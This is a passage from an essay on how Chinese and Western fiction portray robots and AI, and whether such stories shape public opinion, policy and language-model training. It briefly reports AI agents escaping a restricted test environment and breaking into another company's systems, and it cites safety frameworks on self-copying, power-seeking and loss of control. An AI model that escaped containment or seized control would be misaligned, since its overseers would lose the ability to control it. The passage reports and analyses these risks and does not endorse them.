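The last common explanation is official encouragement. Virginia Conn told Domino Theory that technology companies working with the government tend to back Chinese science fiction, which then makes their products seem normal. Her example is *AI 2041*, a book of stories by Chen Qiufan and the technologist Kai-Fu Lee, who has large investments in the kinds of technology it describes. Conn thinks even critical stories can have this effect, because they present the technology as inevitable. So the state and the companies may have more influence over which machines appear in fiction than over whether the characters like them.

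Conn also says that robot uprisings are much more common in American science fiction. She and Nathaniel Isaacson connect American nervousness about household robots with the history of slavery. In *Automaton, Robot, Cyborg* (2022), Liu Yongmou and Li Weibo similarly find racial stereotypes in the older American idea of the automaton. But slavery in America can't be the whole explanation, because the most famous robot uprising is in a Czech play, *R.U.R.*, and Chinese history includes slavery too.

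### A third robot culture, or none

Cheng Lin expects China to develop a "third robot culture" alongside a sceptical Western one, which Cheng has studied mainly in Germany, and an idealising Japanese one. In this practical culture, people would welcome robots as useful technology without dreaming of them as friends or believing that they have a Buddha nature. Cheng cites, among other evidence, the robots used in China during the Covid-19 pandemic and at the 2022 Winter Olympics.

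Cheng's argument is mainly a forecast about real robots, and it is weaker where it discusses fiction. Cheng writes that contemporary Chinese science fiction lacks impressive dystopias, which is hard to accept given Han Song's hospital, where everyone is a patient for ever. The contrast between Germany and Japan is also less secure, because Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* that Germans accepted cleaning robots in public places more readily than Japanese people did.

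At the 2020 seminar that the Berggruen Institute summarised, Xia Jia denied that there is any essential "Chineseness". She traced the differences between Chinese and Western science fiction to China's particular experience of modernisation, including a revolution in which poor and marginal people took an active part. If she is right, the differences may be real but not permanent. Baoshu took a similar view, seeing Chinese elements such as filial piety in many stories but regarding Chineseness as a description of what writers have done, not a rule for what they should do.

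Chen Qiufan went further, saying that a whole generation of Chinese authors, including his own contemporaries, began by imitating Western writers, and that their stories still belong to the Western tradition even when they include a few Chinese details. Some of the films in Huang Mingfen's survey support his view. In *Chaoji yinengren* (2016), a robot sentinel travels through time to kill the heroes' mother, which is nearly the plot of *The Terminator*. According to the seminar summary, the British television series *Black Mirror* has also greatly influenced recent Chinese stories about AI, including Hao Jingfang's "The Question of Love".

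The seminar's co-host was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which has studied stories about AI around the world. *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023) argues that Hollywood dominates how people picture AI in the English-speaking West and beyond, although other cultures have imagined intelligent machines very differently. The book has separate chapters on Japan, South Korea and China, and one on the Middle East and North Africa. Treating these places separately supports the idea of cultural difference, but not a simple division between East and West.

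That division is also the plot of the Hollywood film *The Creator* (2023), in which a technophobic West makes war on an Asia that shelters intelligent machines. Schneider and Yu (2025) open *AI Imaginaries in Asia* with the film and connect it with techno-Orientalism, the habit of picturing Asia as both exotic and futuristic.

In *Beyond poetic nostalgia*, Feng argues that Chinese fiction offers a distinctive way of judging technology, one that does not centre on the West. But she draws on Immanuel Kant's theory of the imagination to reach this conclusion. She also traces the fiction to the May Fourth Movement of the early twentieth century, which embraced modern science. Her account of the difference therefore relies on a good deal that China and the West share.

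Bao and Chen argue that Chinese fiction has so few wicked robots because of technological optimism, but such optimism can explain American films just as easily. In a study of "American-style" science-fiction film, Nie Xinru (2020) describes a group of American films that blame the people in power, not technology, for what goes wrong. Nie thinks American optimism about technology may be one reason.

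### Conflict without evil

Bao and Chen call conflict with machines the mainstream of web science fiction but find evil robot rebellions rare. These findings are consistent because not every war with machines is a rebellion. The robot legion in *Earth Era* invades from outside, and the Advent in *Civilisation* has no master to rebel against. Father and Prototype fight in self-defence. Lei escapes from its makers but later reforms, and Li Yun has a real grievance against her employer. The claim that evil rebellions are rare holds if an "evil rebellion" means that a machine turns on its makers without a good reason and never regrets it.

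But by that standard, few of the Western classics count either. Frankenstein's creature tells Victor that misery made him wicked. The robots in *R.U.R.* have worked for people without pay or rights. A University of Edinburgh list of artificial intelligences in films attributes HAL's attacks to conflicting instructions. Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator*, comes closest to pure evil, but even it sees people as a threat.

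A looser standard, which counts any machine that turns on the people it serves, would include all of these, but it would also include Lei, Li Yun, Zhao's double in *Dislocation* and the battle robot in *Next Gen*. The contrast is sharp only if one judges the Chinese stories by the strict standard and the Western ones by the loose one.

### The stories side by side

The table compares six Western works or groups of works with five Chinese ones. The last column is partly a matter of interpretation.

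| Work | Who makes the machine? | What binds it? | Why does it turn? | Who stops it? | Who is to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* | A lone student | Nothing | Its maker abandons it and others attack it | Nobody; it leaves to die | The maker and the creature |
| *R.U.R.* | A factory | A design without feelings | A scientist alters some robots, and they reject human rule | Nobody; they kill almost everyone | Managers and scientists |
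| Asimov's robot stories | A company | The Three Laws | It finds its own meaning for "harm" or "human" | Usually an expert who works out the cause | The rules, or whoever adjusted them |
| *2001* | A computer maker | Mission orders | Its orders conflict | The last astronaut | Whoever gave the orders |
| *The Terminator* | A defence contractor | Nothing that works | It sees all people as a threat | Human fighters | The military and its contractor |
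| *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | A software company | Affection and upbringing | It doesn't | Nobody needs to | Nobody |
| Wei Yahua's Lili stories | A manufacturer | Rules of obedience | Her husband tells her to study | Nobody; the couple go to court | Her husband |
| *China 2185* | A digital old man, who copies himself | A polite request | It wants to rescue traditional culture | The country's leader | The old man, and the voters who connected him |
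| *The Wandering Earth* (2019) | A secret programme | An order to preserve civilisation | It calculates that the Earth is lost | An astronaut | Whoever approved the plan |
| *Qiannian huisu* | People fighting aliens | Nothing that works | They develop it too fast | The hero, by persuasion | People who relied on it too much |
| *The Command of Night* | Another AI | Affection and upbringing | It doesn't | Nobody needs to | Nobody |

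The two groups of stories overlap on most of these questions. In both, organisations and private individuals make dangerous machines, and humans take much of the blame.

Even specific plots appear in both Chinese and Western stories. Huang and Guo discuss the Hollywood film *I, Robot* (2004), in which a central computer called V.I.K.I. reasons that free people can always come to harm, so the best way to obey the First Law is to confine them. In a Chinese web novel from two years earlier, Father and Prototype fence people in to protect them.

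Xiuqi Huang's comparison of Asimov with Hao Jingfang reverses the usual contrast. Asimov's machines become more human as they develop. In "The Bicentennial Man", the robot Andrew replaces his parts one after another until people accept him as human. Hao's machines, such as Zeus, have no emotions and pursue their own goals. The American writer thus imagines machines as partners and the Chinese writer imagines them as a threat, though neither can represent a whole country.

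The clearest difference is how the conflicts end. In the Chinese stories, Chen Feng persuades Lei, the Advent signs a treaty, and Lili and her husband go to court. The conflicts in *R.U.R.*, *2001* and *The Terminator* end with humans or machines being destroyed.

This might show a Chinese preference for reconciliation, but the length of the stories could explain it too. A web novelist with hundreds of chapters to fill can give a former enemy a new role. Long Hollywood series do much the same. The killer robot of the first *Terminator* film returns in the second as a boy's protector, and the original *Matrix* trilogy ends its war between people and machines with a truce. Two-hour Chinese films are less likely to end in reconciliation. Zhao shuts down his double, Liu Peiqiang burns MOSS, and the robot in *Next Gen* is destroyed.

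Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is even harder to reconcile with the claim. A company sells digital creatures that learn as children do, then closes, and a few owners go on raising them for years. The creatures never attack anyone. Their owners worry about running out of money and about firms that want to exploit the creatures. Chiang, an American, imagined people and AI becoming partners through upbringing more than a decade before *The Command of Night*, in which Ren Xiaosu and his wife raise One. If Sanfeng was right that Chiang's story was a pioneer, some of the Chinese stories may be gentle partly because of its influence.

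Chinese stories do differ in the work they give machines. Isaacson told Domino Theory that Zhao's double is "a very socialist robot" because it attends the meetings and banquets that filled an official's life in the 1980s. In recent stories, he finds more robots that carry out children's duties to their elders, such as the one in "Tongtong's Summer" that helps a younger generation look after its grandparents. The deadly examinations in web fiction are just as specific to China. These details support Xia Jia's view, since they come from how people in China have lived and don't depend on a Chinese theory of whether machines rebel.

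### Counting the villains

Only a count across many works could show what is usual. Several such counts exist, but none compares Chinese and Western stories using the same method for both.

The largest study, Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, used a trained model to find the AI characters in more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia and classify each as a friend or foe of humanity. AI was the villain about half the time, a share that had stayed steady for seventy years. A villain isn't necessarily a rebel, and a short summary may leave out a machine's reasons. Even so, the result counts against the first half of the common claim. If the films are mostly Western, as the article's focus on Hollywood suggests, Western audiences have little reason to expect rebellion more than friendship.

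Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018) gives a similar result by a simpler method. The blogger scored 120 films and television shows from 1927 onwards on a scale from minus two (very negative about AI) to plus two. The overall average was slightly below zero, and scores had risen since the very negative early films. The scores are one person's judgement, but they at least cover whole works. Such a list would be hard to use for a comparison, because American companies helped to make 103 of the 120 works and the blogger admits that the sources probably favour English.

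Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, collected 113 films from the Internet Movie Database and ran 565 pages of synopses through software that groups texts by their vocabulary. From the six classes it produced, Peiro, Loup and Aroles derived four roles for AI, which is either an individual or a system and either helps humanity or opposes it. Two of the four roles are hostile, but this does not mean that half the films portray AI as hostile.

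The Japanese study *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) compared nine characteristics of 115 fictional AIs, selected with seven experts from a Japanese association of science-fiction writers. It found four main types: humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. The types differ mainly in intelligence and humanity, which suggests that loyalty may not be the most natural way to sort fictional machines.

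On the Chinese side, Huang Mingfen cites scores of films as examples but does not count how many robots rebel. The examples still show that hostile machines are not rare. In *Huangjin shi'er gong* (2016), highly evolved robots divide themselves into twelve constellations, seize key institutions and purge human beings. In *Shikong songhuoren* (2017), a superintelligence in the future tries to send the secret of building advanced robots back to the present, and a group of civilians has to stop it. Huang calls human subjection to robots a common dystopian theme in science-fiction film. He also divides Chinese robot stories into three historical stages, in which the robot is first a tool, then a new species and finally part of a community with people. He expects robot stories in other countries to fit the same stages.

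A fair test would compare Chinese and Western works from the same years, in the same medium and of similar popularity. Readers who didn't know where the stories came from would record who started each conflict, why, and how it ended. They would probably have to read summaries with the names removed, since names could reveal where a story came from.

### Which stories critics see

Even a careful count would reflect the biases of its sources. Foreign readers know Chinese science fiction through a small number of translations, and Xiuqi Huang thinks the market for these favours stories that seem different from Western ones. She studied the American magazine *Clarkesworld* and the Chinese platform Non-Exist, and criticises the idea of "Chinese-style" science fiction, which treats Western work as normal and Chinese work as its exotic opposite. An editor who wants something recognisably Chinese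 is more likely to pick a story about a robot with filial duties than one about a robot that runs amok in a laboratory, so readers abroad may conclude that robots in Chinese fiction are unusually dutiful.

Official review affects which Chinese stories are available to translate. Publishers in China need the government's approval, and nobody can count the stories writers never finished because they expected a refusal. It is less clear that review makes fictional machines friendlier. An official may object less to a robot tyrant in the distant future than to a satire about meetings, and the films in Huang Mingfen's survey include many such tyrants.

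Critics then choose which titles to discuss. Bao and Chen write about cultural confidence, Chinese stories and a community of common destiny, all familiar phrases in official speeches. This gives them a reason to prefer novels in which people and robots learn to cooperate, though it doesn't make their readings wrong. Western critics have habits too. *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* (The Conversation, 2024) takes HAL, who turns on his crew, as its first example and presents his story as evidence of fears common to the whole history of AI in film. Starting with R2-D2, the helpful robot in *Star Wars*, would give a very different impression of the same seventy years.

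## What the stories do to public opinion and policy

Many millions of people have watched the AI MOSS in the *Wandering Earth* films, but it is hard to find out how the films affected their opinions. Some may have left the cinema more worried about AI, while others were probably thinking about other things, such as the space elevator.

Fiction could affect how people treat real AI in at least four ways. It gives people names and metaphors for AI, it makes some dangers easy to picture, it draws some readers into the field, and governments use it for their own purposes. Each effect would leave a different kind of evidence.

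| What fiction might do | What would be good evidence |
|---|---|
| Supply a name or metaphor | A dated use, with the story as its likeliest source |
| Make a danger easy to picture | An experiment that shows the story to some people, chosen at random, and then compares their views with other people's |
| Draw people into AI | A comparison between readers' careers and those of similar people who didn't read it |
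| Serve the state | Documents that state the aim, and a change that would not have happened without the story |

A borrowed name is the easiest of these to document, but may change very little by itself. A change of opinion would matter more, but it is harder to document because the big international surveys cover how people feel about AI and seldom what they have read or watched.

### Hope and worry in the polls

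The polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*. Almost equal numbers said AI makes them excited and said it makes them nervous, and many said both. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. The previous year's results, in Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, were very similar, with an average of 52 per cent excited and 53 per cent nervous across 30 countries.

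These attitudes changed suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and have moved little since. Ipsos connects the change with the arrival of ChatGPT. *The Wandering Earth 2* also came out between those surveys, but few people outside China saw it, so it can hardly explain a shift across dozens of countries. ChatGPT is a much more likely cause because people could try it for themselves.

The Pew Research Center asked a different question and got a gloomier result. Its 25-country survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), found more concern than excitement. In every country, three in ten adults or fewer called themselves mainly excited. Pew let people answer that they were equally excited and concerned, and in many countries more people chose that answer than said they were mainly excited. Ipsos asks about the two feelings separately, so someone who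 feels both can count towards both of its totals. When an Ipsos figure for one country differs from a Pew figure for another, part of the apparent cultural difference comes from the questionnaires.

Pew didn't survey China. The usual evidence for Chinese optimism comes from an earlier Ipsos survey, which Stanford University's AI Index used in its 2025 report. In that survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent in the United States. The real gap is probably a little smaller, because Ipsos recruits its Chinese respondents online and warns that they are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole.

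### Why the optimism proves so little

The claim that machines in Chinese stories are friendlier than Western ones doesn't show that the stories caused this gap by making people hopeful, because public hope could easily have shaped the stories. Bao and Chen, who make a careful version of that claim, think that confidence about technology produced the optimistic web novels. If they are right, the friendly robots are a result of the public mood and can't be used to explain it.

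The mood also has simpler explanations. Ipsos reports that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks". Someone whose family has become much richer during a period of fast technological change has good reason to expect that to continue, whether or not they read fiction.

Direct experience of AI also influences public opinion. Liu Fawei (2026), in *Controlling AI's Ability to Solve Problems*, a column for the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, cites an industry report that puts China's users of generative AI at more than 700 million by the middle of 2026, over half the population. The column begins with shoppers using the November sales to stock up on tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their AI models. People who buy AI in bulk probably judge it largely by how well it works.

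The content of the fiction is also a problem for the theory. MOSS, the fictional AI with the largest Chinese audience, is ready to abandon nearly everyone alive. If viewers absorbed the attitudes of the films they watched, the success of *The Wandering Earth* should have made China one of the countries most nervous about AI. Viewers may instead have absorbed the films' portrayal of people surviving through courage and engineering. But the theory could then explain either high or low anxiety, so it needs better evidence than a national average.

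Evidence about individuals is missing. A useful survey in China would ask people which stories they know, then compare the views on AI of readers and non-readers of the same age, income and education. But people who already like technology are more likely to read science fiction, so any difference might not come from the stories. An experiment would avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads a story.

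Few such experiments exist, and the best known come from outside China. In Austria, the psychologists Martina Mara and Markus Appel asked 75 visitors to meet a humanlike robot after reading a science-fiction story, a factual leaflet or nothing. They reported in 2015 that the story made the robot seem less eerie. Each group had only about 25 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

By contrast, an American study by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) found that people who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This finding is a correlation, so the films may have changed people's minds or may have attracted people who were already worried. The two studies suggest that a gentle robot story and *The Terminator* have different effects. They can't be used to measure the effect on Chinese readers, and there is no good estimate of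 how far Lili, MOSS or the Prime God has changed anyone's view of real AI.

Hua Li told Domino Theory that people in China, particularly in technology centres such as Hangzhou, take it for granted that robots will play a bigger part in their lives. A person can believe this without being excited or nervous, so the usual questions would miss it. If science fiction has any general effect on readers, a sense that the machines are coming anyway seems at least as likely as hope or fear. That sense would matter for control, because people rarely campaign against something they regard as inevitable.

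### A chatbot called MOSS

Fiction's influence is easier to trace in the names of AI systems. On 20 February 2023, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, led by the computer scientist Qiu Xipeng, opened a chatbot called MOSS to the public. MOSS is also the name of the computer in the *Wandering Earth* films, the second of which had reached cinemas four weeks earlier. So many people tried the chatbot that the service soon broke down, and the team apologised.

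The university laboratory almost certainly named its assistant after the fictional MOSS, an odd choice because that computer planned to abandon the Earth. The team presumably wanted the publicity and did not mean to endorse the plan. The fictional MOSS was the most famous computer in China that month, and the laboratory was competing with ChatGPT for attention.

The chatbot's instructions are better evidence of what its makers wanted. When the team released the model's code that April, the standing instructions described MOSS as designed to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", the same words researchers at the American company Anthropic had used in 2021 to describe what an AI assistant should be. These borrowed aims would have affected the Fudan chatbot's answers far more than its name, which came from a Chinese film.

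Official Chinese projects more often take their names from older stories. Xinhua's *The Dialectics of AI Development and Governance in the Thousand-Li Horse Metaphor* (2026) describes a weather-warning system called Mazu, after the goddess who protects sailors. China has promised to bring the system into use in 30 countries. The name suits the system because Mazu watches for storms, and she is not known for harming her worshippers.

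The Chinese name of China's Skynet surveillance network, *Tianwang*, echoes the *Daodejing*, the ancient Daoist classic, rather than science fiction. The book describes heaven's net, which has a wide mesh but lets nothing escape. Most Chinese speakers would think of that line first, while foreign readers are often startled that the network shares its name with the computer in *The Terminator*.

### The headband and the horse

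The best-known control device in Chinese fiction is the Monkey King's golden headband. In the sixteenth-century novel *Journey to the West*, the monk Tripitaka tricks the enormously powerful and disobedient Monkey King, Sun Wukong, into putting it on. Whenever Tripitaka recites a spell, the band tightens and the pain makes Sun Wukong obey.

In one famous episode, a demon disguised as a harmless human approaches the travellers. The monkey sees through the disguise and attacks, but Tripitaka thinks he has murdered an innocent person and recites the spell. The headband works perfectly, but it punishes the only member of the party who understood the danger. At the end of the novel, the monkey becomes a Buddha and the band disappears because he no longer needs it.

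The "headband spell", *jinguzhou*, is now an ordinary Chinese expression for an unwelcome restriction. A journalist who writes that new rules will put a headband on AI may not be thinking of *Journey to the West*, just as an English journalist who writes that a law reins in the banks isn't thinking of horses. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that the novel influenced anyone's idea of how to control a machine.

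In 2026, Chinese officials and state media repeatedly compared AI to a horse. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping said that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, so that this "thousand-li horse" could run both fast and steadily. The phrase describes a horse that can cover a thousand li (500 kilometres) in a day, and is a traditional metaphor for exceptional talent. The next day, Xinhua added that without reins such a horse might become a wild one that people could not control.

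The image's subsequent spread is easy to follow. On 6 August the *People's Daily* published Meng Fanzhe's *Riding the Thousand-Li Horse of AI Well* (2026), and in November the horse appeared again in the closing lines of an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. The influence of fiction usually can't be traced this way, through a known source, dates and an unbroken series of uses. But the source here is a speech, and the horse comes from classical prose. Its most famous appearance is in a short essay by the Tang dynasty writer Han Yu, who complained that such horses are common while people who can recognise and feed them properly are rare.

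Han Yu's horse is the victim of bad masters, so his essay is closer than the modern slogan to the stories about creator responsibility. In the slogan, the problem is the horse's strength, and the rider is assumed to be competent.

The horse and the headband suggest different policies. A racehorse is kept to run, so comparing AI to one makes stopping it altogether look foolish and leaves only the question of how to steer it. The headband restrains a creature that has already wrecked heaven once, so that image makes restraint look necessary. Still, the Chinese government was talking about balancing development and security years before the speech, so the horse illustrates that policy but probably did not create it.

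Chinese commentators also borrow images from abroad. Two weeks after the November sales began to fill the news, Liu compared humanity to a new driver with a 500-horsepower sports car, and wants such drivers to practise braking. The comparison comes from Martin Hellman, an American winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Liu also wants strict rules for risky uses of AI, such as medicine and finance, and lighter rules elsewhere.

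*How to Regulate AI?* (2026), an editorial in the business newspaper Yicai, calls the history of technological revolutions a series of Faustian bargains, but doubts that compulsory regulation can work. It argues that nobody can estimate the probabilities of unknown risks in advance, that an outside regulator knows even less than the companies, and that binding rules would need a global authority to enforce them. It prefers self-discipline in the industry, with the state dealing with harm to the public. Because Faust sells his soul to the devil, a reader who saw only the metaphor would expect the editorial to favor tight control, which is a good reason not to infer policies from metaphors.

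### Readers who become engineers

The best-known story about science fiction and Chinese technology comes from the writer Neil Gaiman, who attended a science-fiction convention in China in 2007. He asked an official why the authorities now supported a genre they had long disapproved of. In Gaiman's account, the official said that China was good at making other people's inventions but wanted to invent things itself. The official said a delegation had therefore visited Apple, Microsoft and Google, and found that the inventors there had all read science fiction as children.

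This account is interesting but second-hand evidence of an official motive. Even if every detail is true, it is poor evidence that science fiction produces inventors. The delegation apparently didn't ask how many of the companies' other employees, such as accountants, had also read science fiction, or how many devoted readers never became inventors. Clever children with an interest in machines might well have read the books and joined the companies without one causing the other.

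More recent testimony has the same weakness. *From fiction to reality* (Zhang Yage, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, quotes a 24-year-old reader who grew up on stories about robot butlers and is amazed at how quickly real robots have improved. Dan Fan, a former editor at *Science Fiction World*, says that many people who now make science-fiction games grew up reading the novels. That is believable, but it doesn't show that the novels influenced people who build robots.

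Bourne makes a much larger claim, that stories hundreds of years old form the basis of China's rapid growth in AI. But Bourne's own history gives more practical causes, including government funding, Deng Xiaoping's 1984 instruction that children should learn computing early, and the thousands of students who went to Western universities. Researchers seeking funding also would not have wanted officials to confuse their work with science fiction. According to Bourne, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 1981, was meant to help separate the field from pseudo-science and science fiction. Wei Yahua published his first story about Lili that same year.

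Film-makers may now be learning more from engineers than engineers learn from them. Jiang reports that Frant Gwo wrote on social media in 2025 that film-makers used to imagine things and engineers then made them happen. Now, he complained, the engineers finish before film-makers have decided which direction to imagine. He was partly joking and partly complimenting the engineers, but his trouble with the third film's script suggests the complaint was also sincere.

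### What the state wants from science fiction

The Chinese government supports the genre. In August 2020, the China Film Administration and the China Association for Science and Technology issued guidelines on science-fiction film, which the industry calls the "ten measures". The two bodies promised help at every stage, from scripts and special effects to distribution and training, and called for a system for scientists to advise film-makers. They also told film-makers to promote Chinese values and scientific thinking, and to follow Xi Jinping's political thought.

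*The Wandering Earth*, the film that made MOSS famous, became a huge success in February 2019, eighteen months before the guidelines, so they cannot explain how it was made. The state was supporting a kind of film that had already succeeded. For later films, the guidelines show what officials hoped for, but not whether any film-maker who took the money wrote the machine differently as a result.

Officials' interest goes beyond cinema. Zhang Yage reports that the three-day China Science Fiction Convention of 2026, in Beijing's Shougang Park, attracted 216,000 visits, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before. It took in 5.92 million yuan, or about 27 yuan a visit, which is too little for ticket sales to be its main purpose. In March a centre devoted to Liu Cixin's work opened in a former aluminium factory in the same city, where visitors can join the defence force from *The Wandering Earth*.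 Tian Tian, a translator the magazine interviewed, says science fiction lets societies prepare for the future.

Fiction can prepare people for a technology by warning them about it or by getting them used to it. Nathaniel Isaacson suspects that the emphasis is on national pride. He told Domino Theory that some recent Chinese writing about household robots is more about beating Elon Musk's robots to market than about what the technology will do to people. He regards the robot dance at the 2025 Spring Festival Gala as a political performance meant to show the party's competence. The dance, though not fiction, showed a very large audience robots doing exactly what they were supposed to.

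Another aim is to impress foreigners. Marina Yue Zhang, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, notes that *The Wandering Earth 2* opened in China and more than 30 other countries at the same time. She connects this with a move away from combative "wolf warrior" diplomacy, which had been unpopular abroad. But she finds that foreign audiences judged the film very differently, which she attributes more to their values than to their languages. If the film appealed mostly to viewers who were already sympathetic, it can't have converted many people.

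In 2025, Poushter and colleagues found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. This does not measure the film's effect, since most respondents had probably never heard of it. But it is a little evidence that the film would have had to overcome relatively low trust in China to win the world's confidence in the government's handling of AI.

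A film can carry messages besides the one its official supporters want. Zhang says that viewers everywhere took to Tu Hengyu and his digital daughter. The censors approved a film whose most sympathetic character breaks an AI safety law, and some viewers must have concluded that he was right.

### Looking for fiction in the *Qiushi* essay

The strongest official language about losing control of AI appeared in Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay published in *Qiushi* on 16 November. The essay states that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that an AI rapidly improving itself in an "intelligence explosion" might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, the journal's website published an extract, *What Practical Challenges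 Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), which repeats the warning in full.

A reader who has watched MOSS will recognise the plot in the essay's warning about survival, but the essay doesn't cite a story, a film or a fictional character. The warning takes up one sentence, after a passage on autonomous weapons. Most of the essay is about other subjects, such as fake recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, export controls, and the gap between rich and poor countries.

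Qing Yuan does borrow an image, ending the essay by urging readers to ride the thousand-li horse well. The website's extract omits the horse without weakening the argument. One sentence, about machines that begin to think and algorithms that take part in decisions, though it could come from a novel's back cover, follows the wording of questions Xi asked in his July speech.

The ideas have a mostly academic history. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in a 1965 academic article on machines more intelligent than people, and researchers have argued about the possibility ever since. Fiction also plays a part in this history, because Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, the film that inspired MOSS's red eye. Good could therefore have influenced both a Chinese official and a Chinese film-maker without either having influenced the other.

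Real events had also given Qing Yuan reasons to worry. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a restricted environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In the state television report *How Can Countries Hold the Line When AI "Crosses the Boundary"?* (CCTV News, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that people used to discuss such risks mainly through imagined scenarios, but now there are real cases to investigate.

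The case also shows how hard it can be to separate fiction from fact. Another scholar in the report, Liu Dian, explains the incident to viewers as a prison break, which makes the agents sound like characters with a grudge. The comparison may come partly from films, although engineers everywhere use "jailbreak" as a technical term. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University, explains the incident less dramatically, saying that the agents meant no harm. He says they had learned from human data that people sometimes use immoral methods to solve problems, and nobody had effectively taught them that they must not do the same.

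Meng discusses the same incident in an article for the *People's Daily*. When Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse the attack, safety restrictions kept several commercial models from helping. The engineers finished the job with GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model. Meng uses this example, rather than MOSS, to support China's policy of releasing models openly.

Some of the risks listed in China's AI safety framework resemble the plot of Liu Cixin's novel *China 2185*, but they much more likely came from technical work on AI safety. The framework's first version, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists the risk that an AI could acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The second version, in 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The pulsars in the novel do nearly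 everything on the 2024 list. However, the same risks had appeared in technical writing for years, and in 2023 American evaluators tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself.

A similar question is whether fiction inspired Chinese officials' talk of a stop button for AI. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American research institute that worries about AI destroying humanity, lists the speech among encouraging official statements. Heroes in Chinese science fiction do rush to switches, but factory workers have long used emergency stop buttons, so Zhang could have chosen the phrase without drawing on fiction.

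Accounts of how the rules came about also emphasize influences other than fiction. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) attributes the binding rules that China introduced in 2021 and 2022, before any other country did, to face-swapping apps, investigative journalism and the ideas of technology companies. A later paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), where Sheehan works, adds the growing influence of international debates about AI. In *Progressive AI regulation*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan (2026) similarly writes that regulators stepped in when particular uses of AI began to cause tangible social concern, rather than regulating AI in the abstract.

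Journalism is a useful comparison with fiction. "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", a 2020 magazine report, described what an algorithm was doing to identifiable couriers. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, included an article protecting people whose work an algorithm schedules. System novels had been popular for much longer, but there is no sign that any regulator acted on them.

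This doesn't prove that fiction had no influence. An official who watched *The Wandering Earth* with his children may take a warning about runaway AI more seriously, but he would have no reason to mention the film in *Qiushi*. Influence of this kind is possible, but it would be almost impossible to measure because it would be nearly invisible in the documents.

### President Biden and the Entity

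In Washington, an official did link a film to the president's worries about AI. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The Associated Press reported that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, the presidential retreat, with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The film's villain, a rogue AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

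This is better evidence than anything available for a Chinese leader, because it includes a named film, a known viewer and a witness who was in the room. But Reed's remark was conditional, and Biden had evidently been worried before. According to the same report, he had seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard convincing clones of human voices. He didn't need the film to understand the problem after that.

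The dates also make it less likely that the film prompted Biden's executive order. It opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies and said it was already developing the order. Officials had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022, and Biden had dropped in on a meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023. At most, the film could have made him keener on an order his staff were going to write anyway.

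The film might still have mattered in a small way. Presidents have little time, and a project the president asks about tends to move faster than one he has forgotten. To show that the film had this effect, one would need a draft that changed after the weekend at Camp David, or an aide who remembered being told to hurry because of it. Reed's anecdote offers neither. It was also useful to a White House trying to publicise a long, technical document, because it was the part people were most likely to repeat.

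Films may have influenced Chinese leaders as well as American presidents, but evidence of it is less likely to become public in China. White House aides tell reporters how the president spent the weekend, while the Chinese press does not report what the country's leaders watch in private. If a Politburo member had watched MOSS seal off its control room and then called the ministry in charge of AI, the public record would probably not show it.

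## Chinese fiction as training text for language models

Researchers can test how text about AI affects a language model, an AI system that learns to predict and produce text. They can train two copies of a model on text that differs only in its content about AI, then compare how the copies behave. They can't run a similar test to find out whether Joe Biden would still have signed the executive order if he hadn't watched the film at Camp David.

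Before a Chinese novel can influence a model, a developer has to copy or license it, clean it and add it to a huge collection of text. The model learns from that collection in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. It may then write about AI as the novel does, or behave like the novel's machines when somebody addresses it as an AI. Developers' papers show that these collections include Chinese novels, but seldom identify which ones. The evidence for an effect on behaviour comes mainly from two sets of experiments that appeared in 2026, and neither used Chinese fiction.

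### What developers admit to using

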